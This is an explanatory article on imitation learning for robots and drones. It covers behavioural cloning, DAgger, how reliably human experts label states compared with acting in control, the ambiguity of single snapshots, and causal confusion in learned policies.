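# When an expert cannot say which action is right in a given state, and why comparisons are asked for instead

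## What is an expert asked for when a machine learns by imitation?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a machine, called the learner, acquires a skill from an expert, a person or program that already has it. Engineers use it when a task is easier to show than to specify. For example, a driver can keep a car in its lane but would struggle to write a formula that scores every possible way of driving. Methods differ in what they require of the expert, and some requirements are much harder for a person to meet than others.

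*Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) describes training a small quadrotor drone to fly through a forest by copying a human pilot. The pilot steered the first flights, but on later ones the drone's controller steered while the pilot watched the camera picture and moved a joystick to indicate the correct command. A computer recorded the joystick's movements, but the drone did not respond to them. In one frame the drone is heading straight for a tree in the middle of the picture, and the pilot's command points to the right of it. Choosing the side is easy, but the pilot must also indicate how far the drone should turn, using a stick that has no effect on the flight.

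A state describes the situation at one moment fully enough to predict what follows from each action. A snapshot is what the expert or the learner sees of that moment, such as a single camera image, and it may omit part of the state. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) points out that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each situation. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions over time, and a segment is a short piece of one. A demonstration is a record of the expert carrying out the task while in control.

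The literature does not always distinguish between a state and a snapshot. For example, *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, lecture notes by Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal (2025), uses "state" for a colour camera image. This is harmless in most derivations, but it matters a good deal when a person has to choose an action from that image alone.

### Behavioural cloning and the drift away from the expert

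The simplest method is behavioural cloning. The expert performs the task, a computer splits the recording into pairs of situation and action, and a supervised learning algorithm trains a policy to predict the action from the situation. The algorithm usually picks the policy that makes the expert's recorded actions most probable. The classic example is ALVINN, a neural network from the late 1980s that mapped camera images of a road to steering angles and only required the expert to drive.

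The weakness comes from supervised learning's usual assumption that the examples seen in use come from the same distribution as the training examples. A spam filter roughly satisfies this assumption because its verdict on one message doesn't affect the next, but a policy violates it because each action helps determine the next state. The drone pilot avoided trees early, so most of the recorded flight was in straight lines with trees off to the side. A cloned controller is slightly worse than the pilot and sooner or later comes closer to a tree than the pilot ever did. It then needs to make a hard turn that appears nowhere in the training data. This mismatch is called covariate shift, and Welte and Rayyes (2025), in *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, still count it among the main obstacles to training robot hands.

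Suppose a task lasts T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and the learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε at each step along the expert's path. In the worst case, a single error puts the learner somewhere unfamiliar and every later step goes wrong. An error at step t then adds T − t to the total cost. Summed over the task, as in the lecture notes, this gives an expected extra cost of ε × T(T − 1)/2. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the guarantee for behavioural cloning worsens with the square of the horizon, the number of steps in the task. In the usual statement of their bound, the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

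A learner with an error rate of 0.01 on a 100-step task would make one mistake per run if its errors stayed isolated. With compounding, the sum is 0.01 × 100 × 99/2, or 49.5, so about half the run may be lost. The looser bound T²ε equals 100, which guarantees nothing because no policy can lose more than 100.

These are upper bounds, and an actual problem can produce far fewer mistakes. But the effect also appears when the expected number of mistakes is calculated exactly. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction problem constructed by Kääriäinen in which that number is T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2. For the same figures, this gives about 29 mistakes, where isolated errors would give one.

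More demonstrations do not necessarily help. The same paper reports an experiment with Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. Cloned controllers fell off at about the same rate however many laps the human expert added, because the laps were nearly identical and contained hardly any recoveries. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the cloned policy, which often ended up pressed against one, had no example of how to get free.

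Later work showed that the penalty can be smaller or larger than the old quadratic bound suggested. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that it grows only linearly with the horizon if training uses the logarithmic loss, the expert is deterministic, one policy serves for all time steps and the learner's class of policies contains the expert's. Under those conditions, further access to the expert brings no general advantage. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that with continuous actions, the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. Policies that commit to several actions at a time, or that draw from a richer distribution of actions, can avoid this exponential growth. If the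 system itself may be unstable, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid it in the worst case. The case for going back to the expert therefore remains strongest for physical skills, such as steering a drone or moving an arm, because their actions are continuous.

### DAgger and the expert who can always answer

If the learner fails in states that the expert never visited, an obvious remedy is to let the learner visit them and then ask the expert for the right actions there. This is the idea behind DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in the paper with the kart experiment.

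1. The expert performs the task, and the recorded pairs of state and action form the first dataset.
2. A supervised learning algorithm trains a policy on that dataset.
3. The learner's policy controls the system and reaches states of its own.
4. For each of these states the expert supplies the action that should have been taken. The system does not carry it out.
5. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and the algorithm trains a new policy on the whole collection.
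6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat for a set number of rounds. The policy that performs best on validation data is the result.

Step 4 is state labelling, in which the expert says what should be done in a state that the learner reached, while the learner stays in control. An optional variant hands control to the expert for a fraction of the time during early rounds, when a poor policy would otherwise fill the dataset with states that a better one would never reach. Step 5 keeps the old data so that each new batch is a smaller share of the total. Successive policies then change less and less, and eventually the training data resemble the states that the current policy visits.

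DAgger's guarantee depends on how much harm one wrong action can do. This is measured with the action value, or Q-value, which is the total future reward expected from taking an action in a state and then following a given policy. Using costs instead of rewards, let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes every later action. After enough rounds, DAgger finds a policy whose cost exceeds the expert's by about uTε, plus a constant that does not grow with the horizon. In the example of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.01, uTε is 1 if a wrong action adds the cost of one step, and 5 if it adds the cost of five. The lecture notes compare a walker on a flat field with a walker on a narrow ridge. Both may misstep equally often, but on the ridge u can be as large as the cost of the whole task. uTε is then 100, the same as for cloning, so DAgger's advantage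 is gone.

In the bound for cloning, ε is the error rate on the expert's states, while in the bound for DAgger it is the error rate on the states that the learner's policies reach. Those states may be harder to get right, so the same value of ε may be harder to achieve with DAgger.

After 15 rounds of training, with about one lap of data per round, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the kart track. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) separated the benefit of training on states the learner visits from the benefit of having more labels. They trained a simulated robot to push objects aside until it could grasp a target. With 26,373 labels in both conditions, the policy succeeded in 87.8% of test scenes when training included states that the learner had reached, and in 66.7% when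 all labels came from the expert's own runs.

The expert in that experiment was a program that had access to the position of every object and returned probabilities over 16 possible pushes for any state. The researchers updated its memory along the learner's whole sequence of states, so its answers could always take earlier states into account. The expert in the Mario experiment was a planning program that had full access to the game's internal state and could simulate the consequences of each move. Programs like these can give any number of answers, at any moment, without effort.

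DAgger's guarantee assumes that the expert can name an action for any state the learner reaches. The algorithm treats the expert as a function, π*, and collects pairs (s, π*(s)) for those states. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states a common simplification, that each state should have "a single, unambiguous reference action". The guarantee also assumes that the policy supplying the labels is the one whose performance the learner approaches, since π* stands for both. This is true of a planning program, but a person might give different commands from the side than when in control. The guarantee would then hold only relative to the commands given from the side, so a learner might agree closely with a pilot's labels and still fly worse than the pilot.

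### Four different requests

Experts can be asked for several things, which differ in what the expert has to produce. Much confusion about what experts can and cannot do comes from treating these requests as one.

| Request | What the expert does | In the drone case |
|---|---|---|
| Perform the task | Carries it out while in control | Flies between the trees |
| Name an action | Gives the right action for a state that the learner reached | Sets the joystick for a frame in which the drone heads for a tree |
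| Explain the rule | Describes in general what to do, or what matters | States when to turn, which way and how sharply |
| Compare two options | Says which of two actions or pieces of behaviour is better | Picks the better of two turns, or of two recorded flights |

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) mainly distinguishes demonstration, which requires the teacher to execute the task, from advice, which does not. Naming an action counts as advice, even if the teacher does it with the same joystick used for demonstrations. The paper also separates advice about the current state from general instructions, such as if-then rules, which a teacher can write down before learning begins. An expert may be good at one of these forms of teaching and poor at another. For example, a cyclist may be able to stay upright without being able to explain how.

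Whether it makes sense to ask an expert to name an action depends on the kind of action. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, considered the request useful when actions are discrete and the teacher has a way to refer to each one, but impractical when actions are continuous, as with the motor commands for a given position of a robot arm. People often give answers like "turn left at the junction", but they don't usually give a number for the torque in an elbow joint.

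Cakmak and Thomaz also observed what people ask for when they are the learners. Twelve participants watched videos of four table-top tasks, put questions to an experimenter and then attempted the tasks themselves. Some 82% of the questions concerned features of the task, for example whether the way of grasping an object mattered. Another 14% sought a verdict on an action or an attempt, and only 4% requested an action or a demonstration. The participants had already seen two demonstrations of each task and could replay them, which probably lowered the last figure. Even so, the request at the centre of DAgger seems to be rare among human learners. (Cakmak and Thomaz use "label query" for the question whether a motion was correct. In DAgger, to label a state is to supply the action.)

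Some requests don't fit any single row of the table. In an intervention, the expert takes control from the learner, acts for a while and hands control back. In a relative correction, the expert gives only a direction of change, such as "more to the left". Comparisons come in two forms. In an action comparison, the expert says which of two actions is better in one state. In a segment comparison, the expert watches two segments and says which is better. A computer can use many of these segment comparisons to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour in line with the expert's answers.

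### The argument for asking for comparisons

A common line of reasoning leads from the difficulties of state labelling to comparisons. It has two premises.

First, human judgement needs temporal context. People act on what has just happened and on what they were about to do, and a single state presented on its own may lack both. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) argues against DAgger that human teachers rely on memory as well as on the current state, may act differently when the same state occurs twice, and so may provide imperfect labels. *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (2023) adds that human movement control depends on timely feedback, which a person relabelling a recording does not get.

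The second premise is that skill is largely intuitive. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which a person uses in acting but cannot fully put into words. On this view, an expert asked for the correct action has to report knowledge they normally use without stating it.

*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) recommends that the learner offer two options and let the expert choose between them in settings where experts find it hard to name the exact best action and "making pairwise comparisons is much easier". The paper assumes that comparisons are easier and presents an algorithm that learns from them while keeping the number of questions low. The mathematics holds whether or not people find the questions easier.

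Each premise could be true without the other, and each needs a different remedy. If the pilot lacks only the history, ten seconds of video before the critical frame might be enough for the pilot to name the turn. If the skill is tacit, the video would help little. The first premise also doesn't lead directly to comparisons, because drawing two candidate turns on the same still picture adds no history.

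## Do people label a state with the action they would take in control?

Few experiments have checked whether the labels people give while watching match what they would do at the controls. The earliest evidence comes from research on the forest drone, which ran into the problem during work on collision avoidance.

### A joystick that steers nothing

Ross and colleagues observed that the pilot could easily choose which way to turn, but often turned too far without a response from the drone. A controller that copies such labels also learns to turn too far, and its performance can fall quickly.

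They added a vertical line to the camera picture. The line slid left or right with the joystick and marked roughly where the drone would go under the current command, so the pilot could see when a command pointed well past the gap between two trees. This restored part of the missing feedback, but the line did not show how quickly the drone would turn or what the next picture would look like.

The labels also came late. Unlike a pilot in control, who chooses each turn, a pilot who is only labelling learns of a turn when the picture moves. If the learner suddenly swings towards a tree, the correct label changes at once, but the pilot needs time to react and may move the joystick inaccurately in a hurry. Suppose the reaction takes 0.3 seconds. The drone received about ten commands a second, so each label would be three commands late, and at 1.5 metres per second the drone would have flown another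 45 centimetres. Ross and colleagues therefore let the pilot label after the flight, from a video slowed to a third of its original speed. At that speed, the same reaction time makes the label one command late, or 15 centimetres of flight.

Both repairs seem sensible, but there is little evidence for them. The researchers report that the line improved the pilot's commands but give no figures, and they do not compare controllers trained with and without either repair. The flights do show that labels collected in this way can be good enough to learn from. Indoors, at 0.35 metres per second, the pilot no longer had to step in after three rounds of training. In a dense forest, the final controller flew about 40 metres between failures, against about 80 for the pilot. In a sparser area it managed about 50 metres, while the pilot had flown more than 220 without hitting a tree. About 61% of the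 failures in the sparser area involved obstacles outside the camera's view, or branches and leaves that were hard to see, so a better sense of how far to turn would not have prevented them.

### Prediction in place of feedback

People at the controls don't have to get the size of a turn right the first time. They turn a little, see what happens and adjust, and the recording includes their small errors and corrections. In state labelling, the person commands a turn but the scene continues unaffected, so they have to predict what the turn would have done.

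A simple calculation shows how this could produce the excessive turns. Suppose the drone must turn by 20 degrees to clear a tree, and at each glance the pilot adds a fifth of the turn that still seems to be needed. In control, the drone turns by 4 degrees, then 3.2, then about 2.6, and after ten glances it has turned by about 18. If the drone instead flies straight on whatever the pilot commands, it still needs to turn by 20 degrees at every glance, so the pilot adds 4 degrees each time and the command reaches 40 degrees after ten glances. A real pilot would partly allow for the missing response, and Ross and colleagues did not test this explanation.

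In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) similarly expected labels to suffer from "perceived actuator lag", the impression that the machine is slow to respond.

People also find this request awkward in tasks other than continuous steering. *A User Study on Learning from Human Demonstration* (Packard and Ontañón, 2018) had 20 people teach a program to solve a logic puzzle on a five-by-five board. All of them had first shown that they could solve the puzzle reliably. There were only 12 possible moves and no moving vehicle to keep up with, so judging the size of an action or reacting in time could not cause much trouble. In the DAgger condition, participants entered a move for every board position, but the program did not always make it. In the other condition, a method called SALT gave them control when the learner reached unfamiliar positions and took it back later. The learner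 improved faster with SALT, and participants reported less mental effort. However, participants also entered fewer moves with SALT, because they only had to act when the learner was unsure, so the lower effort can't be attributed to control alone. The study didn't measure whether the moves entered under DAgger were worse.

### Ten people teach a robot arm

A more direct comparison came from an experiment in which a robot arm had to separate objects on a table. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, recruited ten students who knew some robotics but not the learning methods in the study. The arm could rotate at its base and extend or retract. To succeed, it had to move at least one object in a cluster of four so that the object's centre was at least 10 centimetres from the others' centres.

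Each participant first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more demonstrations and separately labelled 40 runs by the learner, with the order of these two tasks varying between participants. This let the researchers train two neural networks per person, one on all 60 demonstrations and the other on the first 20 demonstrations plus the 40 labelled runs. To label a run, the participant watched a video of it and used a mouse to indicate what the arm should have done. The interface already included versions of both repairs from the drone project, with the video running at half speed and an overlay showing the size of the command.

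The networks trained on demonstrations alone succeeded in about 60% of test cases, and those trained partly on labels succeeded in about 40%. The researchers report that the difference was statistically significant. The labelled runs were therefore less useful than the same number of extra demonstrations.

This doesn't yet show that the labels were bad, because the two networks also learned from different states. A person separating objects mostly moves forward and nudges from side to side, while a poorly trained arm ends up in positions where it has to back out or change direction sharply. The right action in those positions may be harder to learn, even if the expert labels it correctly.

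Laskey and colleagues demonstrated this possibility with a computed expert, which ruled out human error. They simulated an object that had to reach a target and was four times heavier in one region than in the rest of the space. The correct forces followed a different linear rule in each region, and the learner could represent only one rule. Demonstrations stayed in the region that mattered, and the learner trained on them matched the expert. With DAgger, the learner strayed into the other region, received correct labels there and failed to converge because it had to fit both rules at once.

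That learner was deliberately made too simple for its task, but the arm's neural network was not. In another simulation, with 100 random grid worlds and a perfect expert, DAgger worked better than demonstrations for a simple linear learner and about equally well for a flexible one. So training on states the learner visits is not harmful in general. It clearly helped the simulated robot of Boyalakuntla and colleagues, whose expert was also a program.

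The researchers also looked for the extra difficulty in the arm's data. They tested each network on runs left out of its training, taken from the same person's dataset. The average translation error was 2.1 millimetres for demonstrations and 3.4 millimetres for labelling, and the average rotation error was 0.009 and 0.014 radians. They took this as a sign that corrective actions were harder to learn. But the correct answers in this test also came from the participants, so inconsistent labels would raise the error just as difficult states would. The evidence is also weaker than the averages suggest, because the difference in translation is only about 1.3 times its standard error. This figure is based on the standard errors in the paper and treats the two sets of networks as independent.

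### Five people relabel their own runs

To separate labelling from the choice of states, Laskey and colleagues asked five of the participants to perform the task five times each with the game controller. They then watched their own runs in the labelling interface and tried to give the same commands again. Both sets of commands therefore referred to the same states, which the participants had reached while doing the task normally, without an incompetent learner leading them into odd positions.

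The correlation between labels and controls was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for translation. This means a straight-line relationship with the controls accounts for 36% of the variation in the labels for rotation and about 5% for translation. People who had just performed an action were evidently poor at reproducing it from the video.

This is the most direct evidence that people do not label a state with the action they take in control. The difficulty of the learner's states cannot explain the result, but several other differences between control and labelling might. Participants controlled the arm with a thumbstick in real time and labelled with a mouse at half speed. Even if they knew what the arm should do, they may have had trouble converting a remembered movement into an arrow of the right length. Finding out how much the missing feedback contributed would have required a further condition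 in which people used the mouse, at the same speed, with the arm responding.

Noise in the controls can also lower the correlation. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, observe that people in control also overshoot, press wrong buttons and take roundabout routes. They model a demonstrated action as the intended action plus an error. If the controls and the labels both contain independent errors, their correlation stays below 1 even when the person intends exactly the same action both times. For example, if 60% of the variation in each set reflected intention and the rest was noise, the highest possible correlation would be the square root of 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.60, which is the figure for rotation. The figure for translation would require far more noise, or a task in which people varied the extension of the arm so little that small errors made up most of the variation.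 Either is possible, and the study that measured these correlations does not report how repeatable the controls were.

A correlation also doesn't measure exaggeration by a constant factor. If a participant always gave a label twice as large as the original command, the correlation would be 1, yet a robot trained on those labels would turn twice as far as it should. This test could therefore miss the drone pilot's excessive turns. The low correlations show that labels departed from controls in ways that varied from moment to moment, and the total error may have been larger than they indicate.

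The distinction matters for learning because random errors tend to cancel, while a habit of turning too far doesn't, however many labels the person provides. In one of the grid-world simulations, Laskey and colleagues drew labels at random with a probability of 0.3, and the flexible learner still reached the expert's performance when given more data.

### Errors with a personal pattern

If a person's errors follow a pattern, a computer may be able to learn the pattern and correct for it. In *MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues tried this with a driving simulator. The car had to reach a ball without hitting obstacles, and people labelled its driving by turning a steering wheel that did not control it.

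The researchers needed to know the right answers for some drives, so they began with calibration tasks:

1. Each participant watched a series of prepared drives, some successful and some not, and turned the wheel to show what the car should have been doing at each moment. There were 16 such drives in the set, and the first four tasks served as practice.
2. A planning program found a collision-free path from the car's positions along each drive. A second program calculated the wheel angle that would follow this path.
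3. A neural network learned to predict the difference between the calculated angle and the participant's label. Adding the predicted difference to the label gave a corrected label.

For example, if a participant turns the wheel to 90 degrees where the calculated angle is 60, the network should learn to predict −30. It uses the labels from shortly before and after each moment, so it can recognise a late turn and shift it earlier. Because it needs the later labels, it makes the correction after the drive.

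The network also receives a short list of numbers representing the person's style. A second part of the network has to recover these numbers from the labels and the predicted corrections, which forces them to carry information about how that person labels. The researchers trained the system on 76 people. For each new person, they kept the network fixed and used the person's answers to the calibration tasks to adjust only the style numbers, starting from the earlier participants' average.

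Some people turned the wheel too far and others not far enough, and some responded late while others anticipated. The style numbers correlated with both tendencies, at −0.47 for the size of the correction and 0.49 for its timing. The signs are arbitrary because the network learns its own scale. The corrections improved the labels, measured against the calculated angles, by 55% for the people in the training group and by 37.6% for 42 newcomers. People's errors were therefore regular enough that a correction learned largely from others helped.

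The 42 newcomers then taught the car a different driving task with three methods in random order: behavioural cloning, ordinary DAgger, and DAgger with corrected labels. By the seventh round, every car trained on corrected labels had reached the ball at least once, which never happened with either of the other methods. Over the whole study, these cars reached it 2.1 times as often as those trained with ordinary DAgger and 2.6 times as often as those trained by cloning. The advantage over ordinary DAgger was larger for people who tended to label late, with a correlation of 0.36. Late labels seem to be part of the reason ordinary DAgger did worse, although delay accounts for only about 13% of the variation in this advantage between participants.

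The comparison between the two uncorrected methods goes against the result from the robot arm. Cars trained with ordinary DAgger ended up closer to the ball on average than those trained by cloning, at a distance of 24.8 against 28.2, so the labels were still useful here despite their known faults. Whether such labels do more good than harm probably depends on how much the learner needs examples of recovery and how wrong the labels are. For a car that quickly runs into an obstacle after one mistake, a roughly correct swerve may be much better than no example at all.

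Unlike the relabelling test, MIND MELD compares people's labels with the output of a planning program, not with their own driving. Someone who turns the wheel too far when labelling may do the same when driving, in which case the label accurately records a fault in their driving. The study shows that labels contain consistent, correctable errors, but not that these errors arise only when people are not in control of the car. Recording the same people driving through the calibration scenes would have settled this. The method also needs tasks for which a program can already find the right answer. Such tasks are easy to set up in a simulator with visible obstacles, but much harder to find for skills that people want to teach because no program has them.

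### The same state, a different correction

People's corrections depend on what they think of the learner as well as on the state. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm as it placed coloured shapes in matching holes, and they could push it towards the right hole whenever they saw fit. The researchers told them the robot was learning from these corrections, but it followed a fixed programme in which its planned movements would have succeeded in either 25% or 75% of trials.

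People tended to withhold necessary corrections from the poorly performing robot and were more likely to give unnecessary ones to the good robot. The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would trust the better robot too much and miss its mistakes. The participants moved the arm with their hands and felt it respond, so a lack of feedback can't explain this result.

The result concerns when people correct, not how large a correction they give. It still matters for DAgger, which pools labels from every round. The learner is clumsy in the first round and usually competent by the last. If people judge it by different standards as it improves, the combined dataset may contain contradictory labels for the same state.

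### Restoring the feedback

All the experiments on labelling a moving vehicle or arm used very simple controls. The drone pilot and the drivers set one number at each moment, and the people teaching the arm set two. *RoboCopilot* (2025) notes that relabelling with a joystick or wheel is easier for drones and cars than for robots with many joints. A person who can't give two numbers reliably is unlikely to do better with the ten joint positions of a robot hand, and recent projects with such hands have mostly stopped asking people for these labels.

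*VR-DAgger* (Zurbrügg, Portela and colleagues, 2026) has a person review what the learner did, as in state labelling, but the person answers by taking control. A simulated robot hand with ten joints first attempts a task alone. If it fails, the system replays the part of the attempt where the policy was least certain in a virtual-reality headset. The operator then takes over the hand and acts out a correction, and the simulated objects respond. This raised success by up to 23 percentage points over behavioural cloning in tasks such as opening a drawer and turning a valve. The study had no group that labelled the same clips without control, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from letting operators see the effects of their actions.

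Reaction delay remains a problem even when the expert can take control. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, saw it when people supervised simulated cars. Sometimes the supervisor didn't react in time, and sometimes they watched a small mistake develop in the hope that the car would recover. To measure the effect of delay, the researchers used a simulated walking figure with a program as its expert, and varied how long the program waited before it stepped in. With datasets of equal size, the average reward was 4,165 for short delays, 3,714 for medium ones and 3,343 for long ones, a loss of about 20% from the shortest to the longest. Whereas a late label in state labelling attaches an action to the wrong picture, a late intervention still gives the right action for the state in which it happens, but leaves out the earlier states where a smaller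 correction would have been enough.

*Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) deals with late corrections by letting the operator rewind the robot. A computer stores the last five seconds of movement, so an operator who notices an error can return the robot to a point before the error began and take over from there. The operator still labels without full control for the first two seconds, because the robot's fingers move gradually from the policy's last command to the operator's to avoid a jolt, while the computer records the operator's full command as the correct action. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) instead shows people a preview of the robot's planned motion in the real workspace, so that they can step in before it goes wrong.

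*Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026) still labels states with actions, but uses trained policies instead of people to do it. People correct the robot by taking control, and policies trained on those corrections then relabel the situations recorded in the robot's older runs with new actions. These policies can label any number of old recordings without the fatigue or delayed reactions of a person, but their information about the right action still comes from the people who took control.

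## What can a snapshot leave out?

Two frames from a drone's camera can look identical and still call for different turns. The world may differ in a way the frame doesn't show, or the pilot may be partway through a different manoeuvre. Both turns may also be equally good. How this affects someone who has to name an action from a single frame depends on which explanation is true.

### Hidden facts, plans and free choices

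A snapshot can omit a fact about the world. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car with a forward-facing camera. One frame doesn't show how fast the vehicles ahead are moving, whether another car is alongside, or that a pedestrian walked behind a parked van two seconds earlier. These facts are part of the state because they affect what happens if the car brakes or drives on. A person who labels the frame "drive on" may therefore be wrong even if they read the picture correctly.

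A snapshot can also leave out what the machine has already done. In *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot had to put two lemons into a bowl and then press a button. The camera can't see a lemon once it is in the bowl, so the next action depends on how many lemons the robot has already put in, which the picture doesn't show.

A snapshot may also leave out a plan that the expert has already begun. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, trained a simulated robot to carry a brick from one side of a table to the centre, withdraw, and then carry it back to where it came from. A picture of the gripper holding the brick halfway looks much the same in both directions, but a label that sends the brick towards the centre is right only on the way out. When the robot pushed a block instead, the direction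 was easier to tell from a picture, because the pusher is on a different side of the block in each direction. Robots with very short histories could usually complete the pushing movements, even if they returned the block to the wrong side, but they often failed at the grasping ones.

Sometimes the snapshot leaves nothing out, and the expert has several good actions. If a tree is directly ahead of a drone with equal gaps on both sides, "left" and "right" are both correct labels. But once the drone has begun to swing left, a label of "right" would steer it back toward the tree, and a still picture may not show that the swing has started.

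### The best accuracy a snapshot allows

When the expert's action depends on history, there is a limit to how often anyone can predict it from the snapshot alone. Let x be the snapshot, h the history that led to it and a the action. Someone who sees only x faces a mixture over all the histories that could have produced it:

P(a | x) = Σₕ P(h | x) × P(a | x, h)

Someone who answers with action a for snapshot x matches the expert with probability P(a | x). The best answer is therefore the most likely action, and its probability is the highest possible accuracy for that snapshot. The highest possible overall accuracy is the average of these highest probabilities over all snapshots, weighted by how often each occurs.

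Suppose the frame shows a tree dead ahead, and the pilot turns left after 70% of the histories that lead to this frame and right after the other 30%. Always answering "left" matches the pilot 70% of the time, and no rule based on the frame alone can do better. Answering "left" and "right" at random in the pilot's proportions matches only 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of the time. If such frames make up a tenth of the flight and all the others determine the action, the best possible match rate for the whole flight is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 97%.

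The error rate ε in the guarantees for behavioural cloning and DAgger therefore can't fall below 0.03 in this example, however many frames the pilot labels. Over T = 100 steps, DAgger's bound on the extra cost, uTε, is then at least 3u, where u is the most that one wrong action can add.

The ceiling applies to how often the drone agrees with the pilot, not to how well it flies. If both gaps are safe, a drone that always turns left disagrees with the pilot 30% of the time and never hits anything. If the pilot turned right because of a branch on the left that has since moved out of view, the same drone flies into the branch in 30% of these encounters. The disagreement rate is the same in both cases, so it alone doesn't show whether the drone flies safely.

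### Averaging good actions into a bad one

A learner can do harm by combining several good actions. Many learners that output a number train on squared error, the square of the difference between the learner's turn and the expert's. Suppose the pilot turns 20 degrees left in half of the cases and 20 degrees right in the other half. A learner that always turns 20 degrees left has a squared error of 0 in half of the cases and 40², or 1,600, in the other half, which averages 800. A learner that always flies straight has a squared error of 20², or 400, every time. Training therefore favours flying straight into the tree, even though the pilot never did so.

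If 70% of the labels are 20-degree turns to the left and 30% are 20-degree turns to the right, the best output under squared error is a turn of 8 degrees to the left. Its average penalty is 336, against 480 for a full left turn, but the turn is too small to clear a tree that requires 20 degrees. More data only brings the learner closer to this average. The same thing happens if two labellers each follow a sensible habit, one always passing trees on the left and the other on the right.

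The usual remedy is to let the learner represent more than one action. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift in robotics from predicting a single target action to modeling the whole distribution of demonstrations. A diffusion policy, for example, starts from random numbers and refines them in steps into a short sequence of actions. It can turn left on one flight and right on the next without producing the average of the two.

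Such a policy still has to stick to its choice. If it chose a side at random at each of five frames, with equal odds, it would choose the same side all five times in only one case out of 16. Agarwal and colleagues saw this kind of failure in the brick task when the policy received only four frames of history. It switched between moving to the centre and withdrawing, and the jittery movements led to collisions and failed grasps.

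### Memory helps learners to imitate people

An obvious response is to give the learner the history too. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, compared behavioural cloning with and without a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier moments. In a simulated task where two robot arms had to clear a bin and pass a hammer between them, memory raised the success rate from 17% to 71% with demonstrations from one experienced operator. In a simpler task, placing a square nut on a rod, the rate rose only from 79% to 84%.

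Memory helped more on the nut task when the demonstrations came from six operators of varying skill, raising success from 53% to 78%. This is what we would expect if the operators had hidden plans, because operators with different strategies may act differently in the same situation, and the recent past can reveal which strategy is under way. Memory added only about four or five percentage points when the data came from a trained program. But the networks could also have used memory to work out speeds, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

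The one exception was the hardest task, assembling a frame and hanging a wrench on it, where memory lowered success from 29% to 19% when the learner received exact object positions. With camera images, memory raised success on the same task from 20% to 67%.

### The copycat problem

Giving a learner more information can make it perform worse, even when it predicts the expert's actions better. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the dashboard can predict the expert's braking well from the light. When that network drives, it brakes only if the light is on, but the light comes on only if it brakes. A network without the dashboard in its input has to rely on the view of the road, such as a pedestrian ahead, and drives better. This is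 causal confusion, in which a learner treats something that accompanies the expert's action as its cause.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in several simple control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the learner's input. These learners needed many more demonstrations to do as well as learners without the extra information, or never caught up. In Pong, the learner with the extra information predicted unseen demonstrations better but scored lower when it played. The paper also cites earlier results from a driving simulator, where a learner given the car's past path predicted the expert's actions better than one without it. When it drove, however, it covered little more than half the distance and had about twice as many collisions.

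Past frames create the same problem because they reveal what the expert was just doing. Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem. Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 30 seconds and then drives for another 30, with a camera recording ten frames a second. A rule that repeats the previous action is wrong on only one of the 600 frames, the one where the driver pulls away. This rule can be more accurate on the expert's data than any rule that sees only the current frame, but a car controlled by it never leaves the traffic light. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, because the paper finds low error on both the training data and the held-out validation data.

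Wen and colleagues tested whether real learners do this by training policies on two consecutive frames in six simulated control tasks, with all speeds removed from the input. They measured how well a separate network could predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the learner's actions were more predictable than the expert's. Some learners trained to imitate a running figure never started to move.

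The second frame still improved the reward in five of the six tasks. A two-legged walker scored 592 with it and 363 without it, but the expert scored 2,428. DAgger with 1,000 queries to the expert raised the walker's score to 2,170.

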